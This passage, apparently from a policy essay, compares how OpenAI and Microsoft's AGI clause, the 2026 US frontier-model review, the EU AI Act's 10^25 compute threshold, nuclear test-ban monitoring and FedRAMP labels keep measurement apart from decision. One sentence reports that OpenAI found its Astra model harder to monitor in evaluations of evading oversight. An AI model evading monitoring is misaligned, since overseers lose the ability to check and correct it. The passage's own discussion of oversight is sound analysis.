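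The charter defines AGI in terms of work, and the evidence of Astra's ability to do work was thinner. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI had left GDPval, its benchmark of economically valuable tasks, out of the launch materials. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor on a related benchmark covering 44 occupations, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. None of these results rules out AGI under the charter, which sets no pass mark. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would probably never be a single test for something defined as general. Five experts given the same evidence could easily split three to two, and the result would then depend on who chose the fifth.

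The reported profit test would have raised a different problem, because AI researchers have no special skill in forecasting profits. It is also unclear whether this test was still in the contract. The US$100 billion figure came from the cap on investors' returns, and the restructuring of October 2025 replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, as OpenAI's *Our structure* describes. The companies assured the public in February that the definition was unchanged, but they had not published it.

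Altman's comments on AGI gave little reason to expect a clear definition. The Decoder reports that he called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to have a panel verify that it had been achieved. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also planned to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that meant when the time came. A company can set itself a target this way, but when a contract leaves a term undefined until money is due, each side has an incentive to choose the definition that favours it.

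### Dates or a safeguard

For payments, fixed dates seem clearly better. Neither company can bring forward the end of 2030 by training a better model or delay it by disputing a benchmark. In announcing the April amendment, OpenAI stressed predictability, which matters to companies planning data centres years ahead. Fixed dates also remove a financial reason to exaggerate or play down what a model can do. Brockman could say what he thought of Astra in September without Microsoft's lawyers treating it as a claim on the revenue share. But he also risked nothing under the contract by saying it, and Siegler took the remark as marketing.

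A fixed date is also arbitrary, since nothing about the technology makes 2032 the right year for a licence to end. Microsoft would still have rights to undisputed AGI for five more years if OpenAI developed it in 2027, and the licence will expire even if nobody ever develops it. But both companies can price that risk when they sign, which they could hardly do with a panel whose criteria were unknown.

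The objection to fixed dates is that the AGI exception was meant to keep AGI out of one company's commercial control, not only to settle financial terms, and a fixed date can't do that. Anyone who thought OpenAI's mission depended on the exception has good reason to object that two companies removed it in a private negotiation, although the people it was supposed to protect were not parties to the contract.

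However, the companies had given up most of that protection before April 2026. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI, so even a unanimous panel could not have kept such a model from Microsoft before the end of 2032. Verification would have ended the payments and the research rights, and perhaps the exclusivity. The April amendment ended the exclusivity immediately, without any finding about AGI. This slightly reduces the risk of concentrating power in Microsoft, because OpenAI can now license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider.

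The original safeguard may also have been weaker than it looked. It depended on the directors' willingness to withhold OpenAI's best product from the investor that supplied much of its money and computing power. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A board that could not make that decision last would probably also have struggled to enforce a declaration of AGI against Microsoft.

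OpenAI now relies on corporate control to protect its mission. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee oversees safety practices across both organisations. These powers do not depend on a definition of AGI, so the Foundation can act on a dangerous model whether or not anyone calls it AGI. This improves on the earlier safeguard, which took effect only after AGI was declared. But largely the same people supervise the business and run it, because for at least the first year after the restructuring, every Foundation director except the chair of the safety committee also sits on the company's board.

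The companies could have tied the payments to dates and kept a separate rule on who may control the most capable systems, with published criteria and a panel that someone other than OpenAI could call on. That would have been hard to draft, and Microsoft would have had little reason to accept it. As things stand, if the Foundation decided that a new model was AGI and too important to share with a single investor, Microsoft's licence would apparently still cover it through 2032, subject to any safety guardrails in the unpublished contract.

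## Thresholds for frontier AI models in the United States and the European Union

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote their AGI trigger into a private contract and could remove it by agreement. Governments now have triggers too, for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The United States uses a secret test of how well a model can break into computers, and a developer whose model crosses the threshold has no compulsory duties as a result. The European Union counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold takes on extra legal duties unless it persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model is an exception.

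People can easily mistake either threshold for an official verdict. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters that the US government had found nothing to change in its review, according to The Next Web. The executive order behind the review does not provide for permits, though a listener could take his statement to mean that the government had granted one.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

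Most of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending computer systems against attack. Section 3, which covers new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

One was a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

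1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

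The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order more loosely, as asking for previews before models reach the public. The period is "up to" 30 days, so even a few hours of access would satisfy the text.

Crossing the threshold does not change the developer's legal duties. The developer can decline to give access and still release the model. The order directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, but it does not require developers to provide that access.

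The order also states that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance is official permission required before an act, such as releasing a product. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a permit system, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no enforceable rights, so if officials held a model for 45 days, its developer could not rely on the 30-day limit to sue.

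It is less clear who decides whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. Those words follow a phrase about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold, and the order names nobody to apply it. Under a later clause, developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies. The director may well decide that too, but a developer disputing a designation might first have to work out who made it.

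The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation. There is a decent case for some secrecy. A published hacking test would show attackers which abilities the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat similar models alike.

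### Why the government asked for access and did not order it

An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft asked for 90 days of access, and Trump declined to sign it because he feared it would stifle innovation. Less than two weeks later, he signed a version with 30 days, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls the only substantive difference between the two versions.

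The president may also have lacked the power to order a review. Ball and Frazier (2026) considered this question in *Kicking the Tires*, a month before the order. The most plausible basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president give defence contracts priority, support the production of critical goods and collect information from industry. President Biden had relied on it in a 2023 order, since rescinded by Trump, that required testing of AI models. Ball and Frazier argued that the power to collect information exists mainly to find weak points in supply chains, and does not neatly cover making a company hand over a model.

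Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test period of two or three weeks at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. If CAISI found that a model would expose critical systems to attack, it would tell CISA. CISA's director would then have to judge whether a "significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, and the agency could spend money from a federal cyber response fund only after that judgment. This separates the technical finding from the director's decision and makes clear who is responsible for the decision. Ball and Frazier also wanted the evaluations to be public, whereas the order made its benchmark secret.

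CAISI was already testing unreleased models by agreement. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access, and that it had completed more than 40 assessments. Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing, so its access depends on the companies' consent and the administration's continued interest.

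### A "green light" for GPT-5.6

The US government was influencing releases before the framework was ready. In late June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI at first offered it only to selected partners, then released it to the public on 9 July, saying it had received a green light from government leadership. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman did not describe the changes.

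The words "approved" and "green light" suggest a licence, but the order had disclaimed licences only weeks before. OpenAI received something better described as an endorsement, a statement by an institution that it approves of something. A law can give an endorsement legal effect, but section 3 gives this one none.

OpenAI still had good reason to want it. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls that banned foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly had to disable both models. Smillie reports that the restrictions ended in late June, after weeks of talks in which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. Ball and Frazier had not considered export controls when they looked for a legal basis for compulsory vetting, but such controls can temporarily keep a model off the market without anyone calling them a licensing system for AI.

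The review is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses it has to consider what else the government could do. In its analysis of the order, Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Altman was relaxed about the talks over GPT-5.6 and said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The process may have been fair and quick, but the public cannot judge because neither side has explained what changed.

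### What the review of Astra established

According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

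By then OpenAI had released Astra, the best-known model to go through a government review since the framework was finished. Altman confirmed the review in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling it a "productive process." He said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

Altman's confirmation and Brockman's remark support only the conclusion that officials reviewed Astra before its release and, by OpenAI's account, asked for no changes. This is notable because the same government had apparently wanted many changes to GPT-5.6 two months earlier.

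But the public cannot tell from the two remarks whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, how Astra scored, which tests officials ran, how long they had, or whether they tested the version that customers received. The Next Web notes that both released versions block the most advanced cyber capabilities. "Nothing to change" could mean that officials thought those blocks were strong enough, that they ran out of time, or that their worries fell outside the review.

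The better the tests are, the more reassuring it is when reviewers raise no objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw and reviewers never raise a false alarm. If reviewers catch nine out of ten flawed models, they raise no objection to 82 models, of which 2 (about 2%) are flawed. If they catch only one in ten, they raise no objection to 98 models, of which 18 (about 18%) are flawed. In the second case, a model that passes review is almost as likely to be flawed as any other new model. When the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

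Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious. A model could have this problem even if it scored well below the government's cyber threshold.

The review also did not give OpenAI a permit. If Astra caused damage, OpenAI could cite the review as evidence that it had acted carefully, but the order would not protect it from a lawsuit.

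### Europe's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 51 creates a stricter category for models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

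Testing for high-impact capabilities is difficult, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

Developers commonly estimate the total with a simple formula:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is:

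> 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25

The model exceeds the threshold by 20%. With the same number of parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the result would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

The formula is approximate. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts estimates that the provider, meaning the company that develops the model or puts it on the market, believes to be accurate within 30%. For the model above, that margin runs from about 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The formula also covers only the main training run, but according to the Act's preamble, the total includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. A provider close to the threshold would be wise to notify the Commission instead of relying on the formula.

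### Notification, objections and designation

Article 52 sets out what happens next.

1. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can arrive before training ends.
2. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
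3. The Commission assesses the arguments. If it rejects them, the model stays in the stricter category.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has told it about, or one below the compute line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

If the provider doesn't object, the Commission doesn't have to make an individual determination. The duties that the legislature attached to the presumption apply automatically. They include testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Nothing in the Act suspends these duties while the Commission considers an objection.

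This resembles Robodebt's treatment of averaged income, except that the EU's legislature enacted the presumption. The burden is also much easier to bear, because an AI company knows how it trained its model and can afford lawyers, and the presumption requires extra testing and paperwork from it.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission looks at criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Under a separate presumption in the annex, a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider whose model the Commission designates this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

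### Why the number is neither a verdict nor a clearance

The formula does not measure what a model has learned. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens of random characters would cross the threshold without being able to write a sentence. Its provider would have a strong argument under Article 52. A capable model of that size might also be harmless, for instance because its provider trained it for a narrow scientific purpose. Crossing the threshold starts an inquiry and a set of duties even if no official has found that the model has harmed or will harm anyone.

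The reverse mistake, assuming that a model below the threshold is less capable than one above it, may be more dangerous. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula counts only those. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks it tested.

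If a model falls below the threshold, its provider can truthfully say only that the presumption does not apply. The Commission can still designate the model, and the Act's ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, apply either way.

### The Commission's powers and guidance so far

The duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. To do the evaluation, it can ask for the source code or for access through the provider's programming interface. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual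 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to The Next Web, the Commission can use these evaluation powers only once a model is on the market. It may therefore learn from a notification that a powerful model is coming but be unable to evaluate it before release. Under the American review, officials can test a model earlier if the company agrees.

The July 2025 guidelines also give a lower figure of 10^23 operations as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A voluntary code of practice from the same month describes how providers can show that they meet their duties.

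The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of autumn 2026, no designation made over a provider's objections seems to have become public. Until one does, providers have to guess how strong an argument must be to count as "sufficiently substantiated".

### What a company may truthfully say

OpenAI has placed Astra at the "critical" cyber level of its own Preparedness Framework, which a model reaches if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra almost certainly also exceeds the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Axios reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cautious assumption for current hardware, together they would reach the threshold in about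 three days.

| | OpenAI's own framework | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cyber capability, on OpenAI's tests | Cyber capability, on classified tests | Training compute, or the Commission's wider criteria |
| Who makes the determination | OpenAI | The federal government, with a threshold set by the NSA's director | Nobody, if the provider accepts the presumption; otherwise the Commission |
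| What follows | Stricter safeguards, by OpenAI's own choice | An invitation to give officials early access | Legal duties on testing, risk, incidents and security |
| A truthful statement | "We rated this model critical for cyber risk" | "Officials reviewed the model and asked us for no changes" | "We notified the Commission, and the extra duties apply to us" |

A company would be overstating its case if it said that the US government had "cleared" or "certified" its model. In the EU, a provider that wins its argument under Article 52 could say that the Commission had removed its model from the systemic-risk category, but not that the Commission had found the model safe. A competitor would be just as wrong to cite a model's presence on the Commission's list as an EU finding that the model is dangerous.

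Brockman's reported remark about Astra stays within these limits. OpenAI's use of "green light" for GPT-5.6 is harder to defend, because it suggests that OpenAI needed permission. OpenAI could reply, with some justification, that officials had asked it to limit the release and then said they were satisfied, which feels like a green light to a company in that position.

### The case for bright lines

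The EU compute threshold is quick to apply. A provider can calculate before training starts whether its model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can check the calculation without testing the model. The capability tests in the American system require a working model, skilled testers and time.

Fixed thresholds are also predictable. A company that expects to exceed the EU's threshold can read its duties in Article 55 before it spends anything on training. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have looked up in advance what they had to do. Anthropic had to disable two models and negotiate for weeks before it could restore them, and OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public while officials considered it.

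The most important argument for agreeing on rules in advance is that it is easier to be strict before anyone has a finished product to sell. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which he published in 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, before he joined Anthropic. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether such a model will arrive soon can still agree on what should happen if it does.

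OpenAI's critical level works this way. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of its cyber capabilities and began to apply stricter controls, including isolated test environments and universal monitoring when Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model and required an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) before anyone could use it internally. Altman said the release took longer than hoped, according to The Next Web. OpenAI evidently accepted a delay to meet its commitment, which is a good sign that the commitment was more than publicity.

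OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when the new safeguards were good enough, and it launched the model less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Even when a commitment has a clear trigger, deciding what to do once the trigger is met takes a lot of judgement. I expect commercial pressure to influence that judgement, whoever makes it.

### The case for discretion

Compute thresholds become less accurate proxies for capability over time. When the EU's legislators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute in 2023, few if any models exceeded it, so the threshold identified the most advanced models. A company with 100,000 modern chips can now pass it in days. The presumption is supposed to detect high-impact capabilities, but a provider whose model only just crosses the threshold today could fairly argue that it is nowhere near the most advanced models.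 DeepSeek's results also show that efficient training can produce a strong model with compute well below the threshold.

A developer could also deliberately stay below the European threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, or improve its model's answers by letting the model compute for longer on each question, which doesn't count as training. The American benchmark avoids much of this problem because it measures what a model can do. A model that can break into a bank's network would presumably score highly even if little computing went into it.

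The Act gives the Commission two remedies. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block, and it can designate individual models that fall below the threshold. Both take time and bring back the discretion that the threshold was meant to limit.

A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access to covered models but sets no criteria for choosing the recipients. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The worry has some basis, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its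 limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called that move "Orwellian".

The choice between a fixed threshold and discretion should depend on the consequences of crossing the threshold. A crude numerical threshold is enough to trigger a notification and some extra testing, because a false alarm does little harm and the provider can contest it. A decision to keep a model off the market should require someone to examine that model, give reasons and answer to a court. The EU's system roughly follows this division. In the US system, the formal consequences are mild, and the serious ones come from other powers, such as export controls, or from private conversations with officials.

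The US government could fix part of this problem while keeping its tests secret. The NSA could announce that it had designated a model as a covered frontier model, who made the determination and when, and whether the developer had given access. This would reveal no test questions, and the public would no longer have to rely on the developer's account of its own review.

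## Test-ban monitoring and FedRAMP, where a technical finding does not decide

Two older systems deliberately keep measurement separate from decision. The global network that monitors for nuclear tests reports what its instruments recorded, and governments judge whether a test took place. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services (software and storage that companies run on their own servers), gathers evidence about a product, and each federal agency decides whether to use it. Governments seem to have little trouble understanding that a seismic bulletin is not an accusation, but buyers and sellers of cloud services have often mistaken FedRAMP's labels for permission to use a product.

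### From a tremor to a bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for monitoring stations around the world and a data centre, now in Vienna, to analyse their signals. Some stations measure vibrations in the ground. Others listen for sound in the oceans or for very low sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The analysis has four stages:

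1. Software matches signals from several stations, estimates where and when an event happened and how large it was, and puts it on an automatic list. It issues improved lists as more data arrive.
2. Analysts correct the automatic results, remove false events and publish a reviewed bulletin.
3. The data centre applies standard criteria to screen out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear.
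4. Each state judges for itself what the remaining events were.

The screening relies on physical differences between earthquakes and explosions. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault that may be kilometres long, which produces strong, slow waves along the surface. An explosion pushes outwards from one small spot, so its surface waves are weak compared with the faster waves it sends through the earth. The data centre compares the strength of the two kinds of wave. It can also screen out an event far deeper than anyone could bury a bomb. An event that remains after screening is not necessarily suspicious, since it may have been too small for the stations to measure both kinds of wave.

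The CTBTO, which runs the network, can therefore say a good deal about an event. But according to its *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), the treaty leaves it to member states and their national data centres to determine whether the event was a nuclear explosion. States have satellites and intelligence that the CTBTO lacks. They would probably also have refused to let an international secretariat rule that one of them had broken the treaty.

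### North Korea's test of September 2017

North Korea's sixth nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, shows how the stages work in practice.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September, 03:30 | Software detects an event using 36 seismic stations and puts its magnitude at 5.8 |
| About one hour later | Member states receive the first automatic analysis |
| Within four and six hours | Member states receive two more refined automatic analyses |
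| Later that day | The CTBTO's head prepares to brief member states in Vienna |
| 4 September | A senior UN official briefs the Security Council |
| 5 September | Analysts issue the reviewed bulletin, which fits a man-made explosion |
| 11 September | The Security Council condemns the test and tightens sanctions |

North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. In a statement that day, the head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, said his experts were still analysing the nature of an "unusual seismic event" (CTBTO, 2017). He located the event in the area of North Korea's test site, but used the words "if confirmed" when discussing what it might have been.

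The early measurements disagreed. 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) reports that the US Geological Survey first gave a magnitude of 5.2 and quickly raised it to 6.3, while the CTBTO and a Norwegian research organisation gave 5.8. The CTBTO later revised its figure to 6.1. A change of 0.3 sounds small, but seismologists often estimate the explosive yield of an underground test with a formula of this kind:

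> magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The constant *a* depends on the rock and the depth. Raising the magnitude by 0.3 multiplies the yield by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. KGOU (2017) reported that on 8 September the CTBTO took the unusual step of giving its own yield estimate, 100 to 600 kilotons, and that independent estimates were 120 to 160 kilotons. If a rule had imposed sanctions automatically above a certain yield, governments would have been left arguing about the value of *a*.

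For the reviewed bulletin, analysts used data from 131 seismic stations and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. They also said that a smaller event eight and a half minutes after the first was not an explosion. It was probably the collapse of the cavity left by the blast. But the CTBTO wrote that the main explosion could be classified as nuclear only once a station detected radioactivity from it.

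No station ever detected radioactive xenon from North Korea's 2017 test. Xenon from the 2013 test had turned up after about 55 days, but in April 2018 the CTBTO reported that there was now very little chance of finding any from the 2017 test. If the Security Council had been obliged to wait for xenon, it could not have imposed sanctions for that test, and a country could have escaped sanctions by sealing its tunnel well. The Council had no such obligation, so it could take account of North Korea's own announcement and the location and size of the blast.

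Leaving the judgement to people also guards against false alarms. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test after a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Seismologists then located the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and the US government later accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

### Decisions that nobody can take yet

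The treaty is not in force, although its monitoring network is running. It takes effect only when all 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it. North Korea, one of the 44, has not signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. WBGO (2017) notes that the United States and other countries pay for the monitoring anyway.

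The treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre in Sweden, divides the future organisation into a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a technical secretariat that includes the data centre. If a state suspected a test, it could ask the suspected country for an explanation or request an on-site inspection. The 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on the inspection, which would need at least 30 votes. The inspectors would report facts, and the Council would consider whether anyone had broken the treaty. The conference could then restrict a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures.

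Until the treaty takes effect, there is no Executive Council to vote on an inspection. The analysts' 109 square kilometres were well within the 1,000 that the treaty allows inspectors to search, but nobody could send them. The political response to the 2017 test came instead from the Security Council, which has its own powers under the UN Charter and had banned North Korean tests in earlier resolutions. Each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a test by one of them or a close ally might bring no collective response.

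Governments can also explain away evidence they would prefer not to act on. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many government scientists disagreed. The treaty reduces this danger by giving every member state the same data, but it can't make a government draw a conclusion from it.

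### What "FedRAMP Ready" meant

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to investigate the same cloud service from scratch. Its November 2025 playbook for agencies (FedRAMP, 2025) recognised three labels. "Ready" meant that an outside assessor had vouched for a provider's security capabilities and that FedRAMP had accepted the assessor's report. The assessor had looked mainly at technical capabilities, and the provider did not need to have finished its full security plan. The label indicated that the service was likely to complete the authorisation process. "In Process" meant that a provider was working towards authorisation, and "Authorized" meant that it had completed the process.

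Under the route described in the playbook, a service became "Authorized" as follows:

1. The outside assessor tests the security controls, checks scans for known weaknesses and tries to break in. Its report gives the results and recommends whether FedRAMP should authorise the service.
2. The provider writes a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses.
3. The agency's staff review the evidence. A senior official at the agency, called the authorizing official, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and signs a letter granting an "authorization to operate".
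4. FedRAMP reviews the package to see whether other agencies can reuse it, and changes the label.

Another agency that wants the service can reuse the evidence, but its own official must still authorise the use. The authorisation letter is a real permission, unlike the government's review of frontier models, which involves no preclearance.

The official has to decide whether the risk is acceptable for a particular use, which the assessor can't decide. Suppose an agency wants an email service for its press office and, a year later, wants to use it for the addresses of protected witnesses. The test results are the same both times, but a leak would do far more harm the second time. An official could reasonably accept every result in the assessor's report and still refuse the second use.

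Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, an agency must presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for its own authorisation. This saves the agency from repeating the tests, but the agency still decides whether to authorise. It remains responsible for its own security and can require more if it shows a need.

### Labels that buyers took for approvals

In January 2026, FedRAMP described how people misread its labels. Providers frequently thought that a FedRAMP authorisation let any agency use their service immediately. Federal employees often believed they could use any authorised service without their agency's oversight. Some security officials assumed that FedRAMP or another agency was watching over a service for them, and some adopted a service without reading the evidence. FedRAMP gave no figures and acknowledged that the behaviour might be limited, but it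 had little reason to exaggerate a confusion that its own wording had helped cause. In a playbook two months earlier, it had invited agencies to use its online marketplace to "find secure cloud tools".

FedRAMP first proposed two new labels, "Certified" and "Validated", with six levels each. It dropped that plan after public comment, and a February notice (FedRAMP, 2026) settled on "FedRAMP Certified", with Classes A to D. The classes describe how much information a provider has supplied, not how secure its service is. The notice stated that FedRAMP has no authority to decide for an agency's authorizing official. It also observed that many commenters had mistakenly treated the old ratings of Low, Moderate and High as an acceptance of risk on the agencies' behalf. The new name replaced "authorization" on 4 May, according to Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x Certification* (2026).

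Providers were still advertising FedRAMP "Ready" status in the spring, before it became a "Legacy" label in late July. One software company announced its new status in *Moodle for Government achieves FedRAMP Ready status* (Loganbill, 2026) and called its product "highly secure". The announcement is ordinary marketing and doesn't claim an agency's approval, but a hurried buyer could easily take the label as proof that the product is highly secure.

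Under the new names, "authorization", which had meant two different things, refers only to the agency's decision. But the change may create another problem, because to most people "certified" sounds at least as much like a guarantee as "authorized" did. Class A, which replaces "Ready", is the lowest class, although people used to school grades may assume it is the highest. A provider can apply for Class A with a readiness report or a common type of private audit (FedRAMP, 2026), and a company at that stage can now call itself "FedRAMP Certified". FedRAMP's page on the new designations still lists the abandoned label "Validated".

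Some buyers had also begun requiring certification to bid. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a July memo in which the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a provider did not need existing certification to win a contract, and that its tender documents must not imply otherwise. An agency can choose a product first and do the security work before using it, so a company without certification may still be a good bidder.

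### A faster process without a sponsor

FedRAMP is also replacing the process behind the labels. Under its older rules, Rev5, a provider usually needed an agency to sponsor its application. Under a newer route, 20x, FedRAMP itself acts as sponsor, and the process relies on providers continually demonstrating the state of their security. According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorisations by the end of 2028. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certification under 20x.

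Removing the sponsor makes the division of roles clearer, because a product can be certified before any agency has decided to use it. It also means the label can appear before any agency official has read the evidence. An agency considering the product therefore has more reason to read the evidence, but may not realise this.

FedRAMP can also withdraw a certification. In July 2026 it tested whether certified services would answer an emergency message. Of those tested, 652 answered and ten did not, even after FedRAMP sent repeated emails and tried to reach the providers through their customers. FedRAMP named the ten and gave them until 4 August to submit a plan or lose certification the next day. As in Robodebt, the consequence follows automatically from silence, but FedRAMP had tried several ways to reach the companies, and their failure to answer was itself a breach of their duty.

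### Microsoft's five-year review

In March 2026 ProPublica reported how Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data, obtained its authorisation. The Justice Department approved the product in early 2020 and began using it. FedRAMP's marketplace then listed it as "in process", and other agencies and defence contractors adopted it while the review continued.

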